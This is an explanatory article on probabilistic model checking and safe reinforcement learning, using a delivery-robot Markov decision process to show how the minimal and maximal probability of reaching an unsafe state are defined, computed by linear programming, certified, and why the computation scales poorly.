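# Bounding the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state in a Markov decision process

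## What a bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state says

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step, an agent takes one of the actions available in its current state. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on that state and the action. The model comes from operations research and control theory. Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, revisit a problem that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1957, about a machine that produces good or defective items and sometimes breaks down. Its operator has to decide when to inspect or repair it and when to order new parts, without knowing what will fail next.

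Engineers use MDPs to model robots, communication protocols and distributed algorithms. Many of these systems have a few seriously bad states, such as a collision or a fall. Engineers often label these states "unsafe" and set an upper bound on the probability of ever entering one. Checking whether a system meets such a bound is a standard task in probabilistic model checking, the branch of computer science that automatically verifies properties of random systems. The same kind of bound appears in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error under a safety constraint.

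### States, policies and paths

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, defines an MDP as having a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state. Each state has at least one available action, and each action has a probability distribution over next states. A labelling assigns to each state the facts that hold there. An upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state needs only the label "unsafe".

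In a small example, a delivery robot at a junction can take either a short route or a detour over a ramp.

| State | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | short | delivers (0.90), falls (0.10) |
| Junction | detour | arrives at the ramp (1.00) |
| Ramp | go | delivers (0.57), returns to the junction (0.40), falls (0.03) |

Delivering and falling both end the errand: the robot stays in that state for good. The fallen state carries the label "unsafe".

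A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Writers on verification also call it an "adversary", "scheduler" or "strategy". The choice may be random, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current state. "Always take the detour" is memoryless, but "Take the detour on the first visit to the junction and the short way on the second" is not, because the robot has to remember whether it has been there before.

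A path is one run of the system, written as a sequence of states and actions. Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines which path occurs, so each finite stretch of a path has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the robot always takes the detour, it falls on its first trip over the ramp with probability 0.03. The probability that it returns to the junction once and then falls on its second trip is 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012.

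The reach probability of a policy is the total probability of all paths that enter an unsafe state after any number of steps. For "always detour", the probabilities 0.03, 0.012, 0.0048 and so on add up to 0.05.

### The requirement

The safety requirement is that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from the initial state be at most a threshold p. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as P≤p(Reach(u)), where u is the unsafe label. A run counts as unsafe if it enters an unsafe state at least once, regardless of when it does so or how many times.

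The bound applies to the set of possible runs as a whole, so with p = 0.05 the robot may still fall on any given errand. Its meaning also depends on what the model treats as one run. If the robot carries out a hundred independent errands, each with a 0.05 probability of a fall, the probability of at least one fall is above 0.99. Bounding the probability of a fall over the robot's working life requires modeling that whole life as a single run or choosing a much smaller p for each errand.

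Batz, Junges and colleagues (2020) point out in *PrIC3*, a paper on a verification algorithm for MDPs, that one path to a bad state is enough to refute safety in a system without probabilities. Refuting a probability bound in an MDP takes a set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the threshold. For example, the fall on the first trip has probability 0.03, which is not enough to show that "always detour" breaks a bound of 0.04, but adding the fall on the second trip brings the total to 0.042.

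### Some policy, or every policy

The robot's reach probability depends on its policy. Linear programming gives a minimum of 0.05 from the junction, attained by "always detour", and a maximum of 0.10, attained by "always short". Forejt and colleagues note that in every finite MDP, some memoryless policy that makes no random choices attains the minimum, and another attains the maximum.

The two numbers divide the possible thresholds into three ranges. No policy meets the threshold p = 0.04, while all of them meet p = 0.10, even one chosen to make reaching an unsafe state as likely as possible. Whether a policy meets p = 0.07 depends on the policy. "Always detour" passes, "always short" fails, and "detour on the first visit, short on the second" reaches an unsafe state with probability exactly 0.07.

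So a claim that an MDP "satisfies" a threshold is incomplete until we know who chooses the actions. If the robot's designer chooses them, the relevant number is the minimum, because the designer needs only one good policy. The minimal reach probability from a state s is written β(s). Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, use it to define a safe set as all states from which some policy keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state at or below a tolerance α. From these states, and no others, a suitable policy can guarantee safety with probability at least 1 − α. The robot's safe set contains both the junction and the ramp at a tolerance of 0.05, but neither at 0.04.

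If somebody else makes the choices, the maximum probability is the right one to use. Forejt and colleagues list several sources of such choices, including an environment with unknown behaviour and parts of a system that the modeller has left unspecified. An untrusted agent is another. Batz and colleagues call an MDP safe only if the maximum probability of reaching a bad state is at most the threshold. The maximum in their running example is 2/3, so the MDP is safe for any threshold of 2/3 or more and unsafe for any lower threshold.

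Confusing the maximum probability with the minimum does harm in both directions, though not equally. An engineer who tests the maximum against p = 0.07 will reject a robot that could have worked safely under a well-chosen policy. If the engineer instead tests the minimum, finds 0.05, and then lets a learning agent choose freely, there is no assurance that the agent will stay below 0.07, because nothing makes it follow a safe policy. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore build a shield, a mechanism that restricts the agent to choices compatible with the threshold.

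The minimum and maximum are easy to confuse when safety properties are stated as lower bounds on the probability of staying safe. Forejt and colleagues state them this way and require the bound to hold under all policies. One therefore checks the *minimum* probability of staying safe, which equals one minus the *maximum* probability of becoming unsafe. For the robot, this minimum is 0.90. PCTL, a temporal logic commonly used to express such requirements in model checkers, also considers all policies by default. To check in PCTL whether some policy keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state at or below p, one negates the statement that this probability exceeds p under every policy.

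A designer usually wants high reward as well as safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues look for a policy with the largest expected reward among all those that respect the threshold. The reward is discounted (later reward counts for less), but the safety constraint is not. They recall that under this mismatch an optimal memoryless policy may not exist, so they admit policies that use the history. In the robot example, let a delivery earn 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every step taken, and let p be 0.07. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at every visit to the junction, takes the detour with probability 5/7, and earns about 0.730. Another policy chooses at random only once, at the start, taking the short way with probability 0.4 and otherwise keeping to the detour for ever. It has the same reach probability of 0.07 but earns slightly more, about 0.734. Taking the permitted risk at the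 start is better because early deliveries earn more, while early and late falls count equally against the safety constraint.

### Deadlines, discounting and expected cost

Several constraints resemble a bound on reach probability and are easier to handle in some algorithms, but they are not interchangeable with it.

A deadline of k steps means that only runs reaching an unsafe state within the first k steps count. If each action is one step, the smallest probability that the robot falls is 0.03 within three steps, 0.042 within four and about 0.047 within six, and it approaches 0.05 as the deadline grows. (Batz and colleagues give the corresponding limit for the maximum.) A threshold of 0.04 therefore can't be met without a deadline, but can be met with a deadline of three steps. This doesn't make the robot safer, because in four runs out of ten it is back on the ramp at the deadline and could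 still fall. A deadline makes sense when the mission really ends at a fixed time. Otherwise, a policy can meet the threshold by delaying falls until after the deadline.

Deadlines can also complicate the policy. Baier and colleagues treat a deadline as a limit on accumulated cost, where each step costs one, and observe that policies under such limits need memory to track the cost so far. The robot can do without this memory only because the detour is best for every deadline.

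The usual constraint in safe reinforcement learning is a limit on expected cost. Each visited state incurs a cost, and the expected sum along a path must stay below some number d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts this constraint over a finite horizon and states that it does not guarantee a cost of at most d on every trajectory. The probability in the paper's safety theorem is the confidence, over the randomness of learning, that all the selected policies respect the expected-cost limit, not the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

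Expected cost equals the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state when the first visit to an unsafe state has a cost of 1, every other step has a cost of 0, and costs are not discounted. Huh and Yang assign costs this way by adding to the state a flag that starts at 1 and drops to 0 after the first visit to an unsafe state. The cost at each step equals the flag if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The costs along any path then add up to 1 if the path ever enters an unsafe state and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the probability of entering one.

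The expected cost no longer equals the reach probability if any of these conditions is dropped. Suppose a fallen robot lies on the ground for ten steps before someone collects it, and each of these steps has a cost of 1. "Always detour" now has an expected cost of 0.5, ten times its reach probability. Counting the cost repeatedly can only raise the expected cost, so a limit on it is safe but too strict. At d = 0.07, it would exclude a policy whose reach probability is 0.05. Discounting lowers the expected cost. If the robot incurs a cost only once, on first falling, but that cost is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, "always detour" has an expected cost of about 0.036. It would satisfy a limit of 0.04 even though its reach probability exceeds that limit.

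| Policy | Reach probability | Fall within three steps | Charge on first fall, discounted by 0.9 | Charge for each of ten steps on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| Detour first, then short | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.053 | 0.7 |
| Always detour | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.036 | 0.5 |

All four columns rank these policies in the same order, which may be why the measures are easy to confuse. But a threshold applies to the value rather than the rank, and the values differ by more than a factor of ten.

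A limit on expected cost can still serve as a conservative substitute. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a limit for a finite horizon T and a tolerated probability δ. The method assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to a safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ, and the probability of any unsafe step is at most that expected number. With a discount factor γ below 1, the probability may exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), which grows with the horizon. Replacing δ/(T+1) with a smaller constant removes this excess but makes the constraint more conservative. With either constant, a policy can satisfy the probability bound and still violate the cost limit.

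Most of these differences vanish when the threshold is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a discounted cost that is never negative and sets its limit at zero, so any policy within the limit avoids unsafe states with probability one. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related result for the probability of reaching a target safely. For a fixed policy, discounting changes the value but not the set of states from which success is possible. Discounting therefore preserves whether an event is possible but distorts how probable it is. This distortion matters because most applications involve events that are possible but not certain. According to *SB-TRPO*, most earlier work in safe reinforcement learning sets positive limits, and a limit of zero has no solution for the delivery robot, which falls with probability at least 0.05 whatever it does.

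### Rules about the order of events

Many safety rules concern a sequence of events, and no single state of the original model is unsafe in itself. For example, if a system must give a warning before it shuts down, a shutdown violates the rule only when no warning came before it.

Rules of this kind can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) define a safety formula as one whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The sequence of events up to that point is called a bad prefix, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The robot eventually delivers" is not a safety formula, because after any finite number of steps the robot may still deliver later.

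For every safety formula there is a finite automaton that recognises exactly the bad prefixes. An automaton here is a simple machine with a few internal states that moves from one to the next as it reads events, and its accepting states signal that a violation has occurred. The reduction to a reach question then takes three steps:

1. Pair every state of the MDP with every state of the automaton.
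2. Let both move together: the MDP changes state at random as before, and the automaton updates on what it reads.
3. Label "unsafe" every pair whose automaton state is accepting.

The paired model is also an MDP, with more states than the original. Because the automaton is deterministic, it adds no choices or randomness and leaves all probabilities unchanged. The probability of breaking the rule in the original model therefore equals the probability of reaching an unsafe pair in the paired model.

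Forejt and colleagues apply the warning rule to a model with four states. When the system detects a fault, it issues a warning and then shuts down with probability 0.8, and shuts down without a warning with probability 0.2. The automaton starts in a waiting state. It moves to a harmless state and stays there if it reads "warn" first, but moves to its accepting state if it reads "shutdown" first. In the paired model, the physical state "about to shut down" appears twice, once after a warning and once without one, and only the copy without a warning leads to an unsafe pair. The maximal probability of reaching that pair is 0.2, so the rule holds with probability 0.8 under every policy.

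## Computing the smallest achievable probability by linear programming

To judge a threshold, a designer who controls the actions needs only the value of β at the initial state. Comparing all policies is feasible only in tiny models. A model with 100 states and two actions in each has about 10³⁰ memoryless policies that make no random choices. Solving a linear programme (LP), which means maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, gives β without such a search.

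### An equation for β

Let P(s, a, t) be the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state t. Then β satisfies:

- β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- β(s) = the minimum, over the actions a available in s, of Σ P(s, a, t)·β(t), summed over all next states t, if s is not unsafe.

The second line holds because every policy starts with some action, which leads to a random next state t, and no continuation from t has a reach probability below β(t). The policy's reach probability therefore can't be lower than the smallest of the averages on the right. A policy attains this minimum by taking an action with the smallest average and then continuing optimally. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, identifies this relation as a Bellman equation, the basic tool of dynamic programming.

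The equation may have several solutions, and β is the least non-negative one. The proof of this also yields an optimal policy. Let βₖ(s) be the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps. Then β₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and putting βₖ into the right-hand side of the equation gives βₖ₊₁. Any non-negative solution x is at least β₀ in every state. Increasing the values in the right-hand side never decreases the result, so x is also at least β₁, then at least β₂, and so on, and is therefore at least the limit, γ.

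It remains to show that γ equals β. A deadline cannot raise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so γ is at most β. The reverse inequality comes from a memoryless, deterministic policy that always takes an action attaining the minimum in the equation for γ. Its probability of reaching an unsafe state within zero steps is at most γ, and if this bound holds for k steps, the equation shows that it holds for k + 1. The bound therefore holds for every k, so the policy's reach probability is also at most γ. No policy has a reach probability below β, so γ, β and this policy's reach probability are equal, and this single policy is optimal from every state.

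For the delivery robot at the junction, the sequence βₖ contains the deadline values 0.03, 0.042 and 0.047 from the previous section. It converges to 0.05 but never reaches it, while solving a linear program gives 0.05 directly.

### Why minimising risk becomes a maximisation

The minimum in the equation is not a linear function, but half of the equation can be written as linear inequalities. A number is at most the smaller of two others exactly when it is at most each of them, so this half becomes one linear inequality per action. The other half requires the number to be at least the smaller of the two, which means at least one or the other. Linear inequalities can't express this "or", so the LP enforces it through the objective, which makes every number as large as the inequalities allow.

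Forejt and colleagues state the LP in essentially this form. Maximise the sum of x(s) over all states, subject to:

- x(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- x(s) = 0 if some policy avoids the unsafe states with certainty from s;
- x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, t)·x(t) for every other state s and every action a available there.

The LP finds the smallest risk by maximising because the constraints already include the minimisation over policies. Any values of x that satisfy the constraints are lower bounds on β. For example, setting x to 0 in every state that is not unsafe satisfies them, but shows only that the risk is at least 0. Maximising finds the highest lower bound. For the largest reach probability, the inequalities become "at least" and the LP minimises.

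To prove correctness, we show that β satisfies the constraints and that no x satisfying them exceeds β in any state. The first claim follows from β's equation. For the second, we apply the inequality for the action that an optimal policy takes in a state s, then repeatedly replace each x(t) on the right by its own upper bound under the same policy. After n rounds, x(s) is at most the probability that the policy reaches an unsafe state within n steps, plus a remainder from the runs that have by then reached neither an unsafe state nor a state fixed at 0.

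The remainder vanishes as n grows. From every undecided state, each policy has a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state, because otherwise the LP would have fixed that state at 0. Since the model is finite, there are constants k and c > 0 such that at least a fraction c of the runs still undecided end within the next k steps. The undecided share therefore shrinks geometrically to zero, which leaves x(s) ≤ β(s). Since β is the largest feasible choice in every state, it is the only feasible solution that maximizes the sum.

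The plain sum is used for convenience. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) prove in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* that any positive weights on the states give the same solution. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues note in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* that one can even maximise x at the initial state alone. This still gives the right value at the initial state, but the values for states that an optimal policy never visits may be too low.

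The same guide describes two additions that may help a solver and leave the solution unchanged. In a state with a single action, the inequality can become an equation. One can also impose upper and lower limits on each x(s), as long as the true value lies between them. For instance, the reach probability of any known policy is a valid upper limit on β.

### The robot's linear programme

Let x₀ be the variable for the junction and x₁ the one for the ramp. The fallen state has the value 1 and the delivered state has the value 0, since a robot that has delivered stays where it is. The LP is to maximise x₀ + x₁ subject to:

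- x₀ ≤ 0.1, for the short route;
- x₀ ≤ x₁, for the detour;
- x₁ ≤ 0.4·x₀ + 0.03, for crossing the ramp.

The second and third inequalities give x₀ ≤ 0.4·x₀ + 0.03, so x₀ ≤ 0.05. Substituting this into the third gives x₁ ≤ 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.05. Setting x₀ = x₁ = 0.05 satisfies all three inequalities, so this is the solution. Therefore β is 0.05 at both the junction and the ramp.

An optimal policy chooses, in each state, an action whose inequality holds with equality. At the junction, that action is the detour. The short route's inequality has slack, because 0.05 is less than 0.1, so taking that route even once would raise the risk. The optimal policy is therefore to always detour. If both inequalities held with equality, either action would be optimal. Katoen notes that the optimal policy need not be unique, although the minimal probability is.

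The simplex method, a standard algorithm for LPs, works through candidate solutions, which it finds by requiring certain inequalities to hold with equality. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (Giro, 2012) shows that, once graph searches have removed the trivial states, every memoryless policy without random choices corresponds to such a candidate. To find it, one requires equality in the inequalities for the actions that the policy chooses.

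For "always short", this gives x₀ = 0.1 and x₁ = 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.07, which are the policy's reach probabilities. They violate x₀ ≤ x₁, the inequality for the detour action. Taking the detour first would improve the policy, since following it with the short route lowers the risk to 0.07. The candidate for "always detour" satisfies every inequality.

Giro uses this correspondence to turn an approximate answer into an exact one. A model checker first finds a good policy using rounded arithmetic. The simplex method then starts from that policy's candidate and computes with exact fractions. If the policy is optimal, the method only has to confirm that it is. Otherwise, it continues to a better policy. When all the transition probabilities are fractions, β is also a fraction, and for the robot it is exactly 1/20.

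### Expected visits and the dual programme

The bound x₀ ≤ 0.05 also follows from multiplying the inequalities for the detour and the ramp by 5/3 and adding them, which cancels the terms in x₁. Other multipliers give other upper limits on x₀. Finding the multipliers that give the lowest limit is a second LP, called the dual of the first. When the first LP maximises only x₀, the two have the same optimal value.

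In an MDP the multipliers have a concrete meaning. The multiplier of an action is the expected number of times that the agent takes it during a run. Let u, d and g be these numbers for the short route, the detour and the ramp crossing. The dual LP minimises 0.1·u + 0.03·g, the total probability of falling, over non-negative numbers that satisfy two balance equations:

- u + d = 1 + 0.4·g, because the robot starts at the junction once and returns there after 40% of its crossings;
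- g = d, because it crosses the ramp once for each detour.

Substituting gives u = 1 − 0.6·d and a risk of 0.1 − 0.03·d. Each expected detour lowers the risk by 0.03, so the robot should take as many as it can. Since u cannot be negative, d is at most 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Each detour has a 0.03 probability of a fall, so the risk at this limit is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, which confirms the answer.

The visit counts also explain why three different policies in the previous section all had a reach probability of 0.07. On average, each policy takes the detour once and the short route 0.4 times. Without discounting, these averages determine the reach probability, whatever the order of the actions. The policies' discounted rewards can still differ, because the counts leave out when the robot takes each action.

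Dividing the counts in each state by their total gives a memoryless policy with the same counts. The detour gets a probability of 1/1.4 = 5/7, as in the earlier example. When maximising reward, a threshold p on the reach probability can be added as a linear constraint on the counts, 0.1·u + 0.03·g ≤ p.

### States that can avoid danger for ever

The constraint that fixes some states at 0 is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot has an extra "wait" action on the ramp that leaves it where it is. It can now drive to the ramp and wait there forever, so the true minimum probability of falling is 0. In the LP, the new action adds only the inequality x₁ ≤ x₁, which is always true, so the LP still returns 0.05 if the modeller fixes only the delivered state at 0.

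The equation for β is now x₀ = min(0.1, x₁) and x₁ = min(x₁, 0.4·x₀ + 0.03), and any common value of x₀ and x₁ from 0 to 0.05 solves it. β is the least solution, 0, but the LP maximises, so it wrongly returns the greatest, 0.05. The dual gives the same wrong number because waiting adds equally to the visits that enter the ramp and the visits that leave it. Waiting therefore cancels from the balance equation, and everything that arrives at the ramp must still cross it eventually.

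An end component is a set of states in which some policy can stay forever while visiting all of them. The ramp with its "wait" action is one, and so is the delivered state. If an end component contains no unsafe state, a policy can stay safe there forever, so β is 0 at every state in it. Missing such a component can cause a large error. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, a system attempts a task and, after a failure, may either stop permanently or reset and try again. The minimal probability of ever succeeding is 0.5, because a policy can choose a risky procedure and stop if it fails. Without the constraint that fixes the failed state at 0, setting every variable to 1 satisfies all the inequalities, and the LP returns 1.

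A graph search finds the states to fix before the LP runs. Katoen describes it as a growing set:

1. Start with the unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which each available action has a positive probability of leading into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing new enters.

Every policy has a positive probability of reaching an unsafe state from any state in the final set. In each state outside the set, at least one action is certain to keep the agent outside, so a policy that always takes such an action never reaches an unsafe state. The search uses only which transitions are possible and does no arithmetic with probabilities, so it has no rounding errors.

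For the original robot, the first round adds the ramp to the set and the second adds the junction, so only the delivered state gets the value 0. With "wait" available, the ramp is never added, because waiting never leads to a fall. The junction is never added either, because the detour leads to the ramp. Every state except the fallen one gets the value 0, so the LP has nothing left to compute.

Once these states are fixed, the equation has only one solution. Let x be any solution, and consider the policy that follows the actions attaining its minima. Expanding the equation n times, as in the proof above, shows that x(s) is the probability that this policy reaches an unsafe state within n steps, plus a remainder for the undecided runs. The undecided states contain no end component, so the remainder tends to 0 as n grows, and x(s) is the probability that this policy ever reaches an unsafe state.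 Therefore x(s) is at least β(s), and by the LP argument it is also at most β(s), so x(s) = β(s).

Forgetting the search can make the maximum too high but never too low, because β always satisfies the incomplete set of constraints. An engineer with a threshold of 0.04 would wrongly conclude that no policy meets it, but would never accept a threshold that no policy can meet.

The LP for the *maximum* reach probability avoids this problem because it minimises over non-negative numbers, so its optimum is the least solution, which is the correct one. However, as Forejt and colleagues warn, reading off the policy takes more care than for the minimum. When the aim is to make the robot fall, waiting one more step on the ramp doesn't lower the maximum probability of falling, so "wait" ties with "go", but a robot that always waits never falls. Such ties are harmless when the aim is to minimise risk,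 since endless delay can only reduce it.

A robot that waits forever satisfies every threshold on the reach probability, including zero, but delivers nothing. If delivery matters, it has to be a separate requirement. The detour gives 0.57/0.03 = 19 deliveries for each fall, compared with 9 on the short route. With "wait" available and a threshold of 0.04, the robot can therefore deliver with probability at most 19 × 0.04 = 0.76. One policy that achieves this makes a random choice at the start. The robot waits on the ramp forever with probability 0.2, and otherwise takes the detour until the errand ends.

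### Where the linear programme comes from

The LP came to computer science from operations research. Forejt and colleagues credit the version for minimal probabilities to three works. The earliest is a 1991 paper by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis on stochastic shortest paths, in which a traveller whose moves have random results tries to reach a destination at the least expected cost. Finding β is a special case in which entering an unsafe state costs 1 and every other move costs 0. Waiting on the ramp is then a zero-cost loop that never reaches the destination. The other two works come from verification: Luca de Alfaro's doctoral thesis, and *Markov decision processes and regular events* (1998) by Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis.

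For the graph searches, Forejt and colleagues cite de Alfaro's thesis and Bianco and de Alfaro's 1995 paper, *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*. That paper cites Moshe Vardi's 1985 work on verifying probabilistic concurrent programs and Alexander Schrijver's textbook on linear programming.

### Checking a claimed bound

LP software can return wrong answers, so a regulator or customer may not want to rely on the program that computed a bound. Funke and colleagues propose that the program also supply a certificate, a list of numbers that proves the bound. The recipient can check the certificate by testing whether the numbers satisfy certain inequalities, without solving the LP again.

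The idea rests on Farkas' lemma. Either a system of linear inequalities has a solution, or one can multiply the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. β at the initial state is below 0.07 exactly when no x satisfies the LP's constraints with x₀ ≥ 0.07. When this holds, the lemma guarantees that there are multipliers that prove it. These are the dual variables, one for each action.

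The x(s) certify the opposite claim, that no policy has a risk below a certain value, because any numbers that satisfy the LP's constraints are lower bounds on β. Certificates for the maximum reach probability work the same way with the inequalities reversed. The table gives one example of each kind for the original robot, without "wait".

| Claim | Certificate | What the recipient checks |
|---|---|---|
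| Some policy has a reach probability of at most 0.07 | short 0, detour 1.7, go 1.7 | Junction: 1.7 − 0.4 × 1.7 = 1.02 ≥ 1. Ramp: 1.7 − 1.7 ≥ 0. Risk: 0.03 × 1.7 = 0.051 ≤ 0.07 |
| Every policy has a reach probability of at least 0.045 | junction 0.045, ramp 0.045 | 0.045 ≤ 0.1. 0.045 ≤ 0.045. 0.045 ≤ 0.4 × 0.045 + 0.03 = 0.048 |
| Every policy has a reach probability of at most 0.10 | junction 0.10, ramp 0.07 | 0.10 ≥ 0.1. 0.10 ≥ 0.07. 0.07 ≥ 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.07 |
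| Some policy has a reach probability of at least 0.10 | short 1, detour 0, go 0 | Junction: 1 ≤ 1. Ramp: 0 ≤ 0. Risk: 0.1 × 1 ≥ 0.10 |

Funke and colleagues prove that every true claim of these four kinds has a certificate, which need not be optimal. For example, the 1.7 in the first row is the exact visit count, 5/3, rounded up. The certificate is still valid because the conditions are inequalities and the threshold leaves some slack. A claim with no slack, such as "at most 0.05", needs the exact fractions. The first certificate also yields a policy that meets the threshold. Its only positive number at the junction is for the detour, so the policy takes the detour.

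Certificates for lower bounds, as in the second row, can also help explain why a threshold is out of reach. Funke and colleagues show that each certificate corresponds to a part of the model that is enough to prove the bound by itself, and the more zeros the certificate contains, the smaller that part is. An engineer could look in that part for the source of the risk. Finding the smallest such part is NP-complete, even in models without choices or loops, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They therefore offer a heuristic, based on linear programming, that looks for small parts without guaranteeing the smallest.

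These results assume that the model has no end components other than the final states. A standard preparatory step merges each of any others into a single state. Adding "wait" to the ramp violates the assumption, and the numbers in the second row then still pass every test even though the true minimum is 0 and the claim is false. The first row remains a valid proof, because β satisfies the LP's inequalities with or without end components, and the multipliers bound every solution of those inequalities. A recipient can therefore confirm by arithmetic alone that some policy meets the threshold, but must also repeat the graph search to confirm that no policy does.

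## Why the cost grows with the state space: what has been proved

An algorithm can compute β by solving the LP in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states. But the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system, an effect that verification researchers call state explosion. Adding one more sensor or robot to a model changes its description by a few lines but may at least double the number of states.

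### The size of the linear programme

The LP for β has one variable for each state that the graph search leaves undecided, and one inequality for each action available in each of those states. The delivery robot's LP has two variables and three inequalities. The survey *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013; first presented in 1995) gives the same kind of count for discounted costs, with N variables and NM constraints for N states with M actions each.

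The number of possible transitions matters too, because each inequality contains only the state itself and the states that the action can lead to. A model with a million undecided states, four actions in each and five possible next states per action gives an LP with a million variables, four million inequalities and at most 24 million non-zero coefficients. A full table of probabilities for every combination of state, action and next state would have four trillion entries.

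### What LP algorithms guarantee

In *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020) describe it as well known that solving the LP gives both the minimal and the maximal reach probability in polynomial time. Hartmanns and colleagues know of no other polynomial-time approach. The polynomial-time guarantee comes from general LP algorithms, such as the interior-point method that Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984. Interior-point methods move through the inside of the region that the inequalities allow, rather than from corner to corner.

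For these algorithms, "polynomial" means polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and in the number of bits needed to write down the probabilities. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, contrast this with a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of arithmetic operations and comparisons depends only on the numbers of states and actions. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists for all LPs, a question Stephen Smale included in his 1998 list of open problems. The strongly polynomial bounds that Zhong and Ye cite for ordinary MDPs require either a fixed discount factor or transitions without randomness, and neither condition holds when computing a reach probability in a random system.

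A polynomial bound also doesn't make an algorithm fast. Littman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the polynomial-time LP algorithms were so slow in practice that people rarely used them. Benchmarks can test whether this is true of current solvers. Parallel computing probably won't provide a general shortcut either. Littman and colleagues report a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that solving MDPs is P-complete under the usual cost criteria. An efficient parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem would mean that every problem solvable in polynomial time has one, which most researchers consider unlikely.

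The simplex method, which moves from corner to corner, has a weaker guarantee. It always finishes, but Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that a standard rule for choosing the next corner can lead it through exponentially many corners. Littman and colleagues caution that LPs like Klee and Minty's might never arise from an MDP. They also describe an MDP by Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon on which another rule leads the method through exponentially many corners.

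This MDP has a row of decision states numbered 0 to n and a parallel row of random states. In each decision state before the last, the agent either continues along its row or crosses to the next random state. From a random state, it moves to the next random state or back to the next decision state, each with probability 1/2. Leaving the last decision state has a cost of 1 and all other moves have a cost of 0, so the expected cost is the probability of reaching that state. If we label that state unsafe, the policy that never crosses reaches it with probability 1, while the best policy crosses at the last opportunity and reaches it with probability 0.

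These two policies differ in one action. But suppose an algorithm starts from "never cross" and always changes the action in the lowest-numbered state where a change helps. An early crossing lowers the risk a little, then becomes a mistake once a later state has improved, and the algorithm has to undo it. With four choices it makes 15 changes and passes through all 16 policies. With n choices it makes 2ⁿ − 1 changes, so a model with 30 choices and 62 states takes more than a billion changes. Changing one action at a time corresponds to a step of the simplex method, so the example is also a bad case for simplex under this rule. The model itself is easy, though, because the graph search from the previous section immediately finds that β is 0 in every decision state before the last.

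### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, improves many states at once. Each round has two steps:

1. Compute the value of the current policy in every state by solving a system of linear equations.
2. In every state where another action looks better according to these values, switch to the best-looking one.

For the delivery robot, one round changes the policy from "always short" to "always detour", and the next round finds no improvement. Littman and colleagues estimate that each round takes about N³ operations for the equations and MN² for the switches, so the total time is polynomial exactly when the number of rounds is polynomial. Every round that changes the policy makes it strictly better, so the algorithm never returns to an old policy and must stop, but there are exponentially many policies it could visit.

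Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, constructed MDPs on which policy iteration visits exponentially many policies. Its successive policies imitate an n-bit binary counter and pass through every number the counter can show. Each bit has an action that eventually leads to a valuable state, but takes (10n + 4)·2ⁿ steps on average to get there, which is over 100,000 steps for n = 10. Until the policy uses this action, looking one step ahead shows almost no gain from it. Meanwhile, a chain of other states offers small but more visible gains, and it does so for more rounds when the bit is higher, so the low bits switch on first. When a higher bit switches on, the values change in a way that resets all the lower bits, and the count continues.

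Fearnley proved this for total reward and long-run average reward, not directly for reach probabilities. Hartmanns and colleagues nevertheless state that, without discounting, both policy iteration and value iteration take exponential time in the worst case.

Policy iteration can be slow even without randomness. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, built another binary counter from discounted MDPs in which every action has only one possible result and no state has more than two actions. Their discount factor is 1 − 1/(4ᴺ·r), where N is the number of states and r is the largest reward before they shift all rewards to be non-negative, so it approaches 1 extremely fast as N grows. On the same kind of MDP, a rule that changes the action only in the state with the largest improvement is strongly polynomial.

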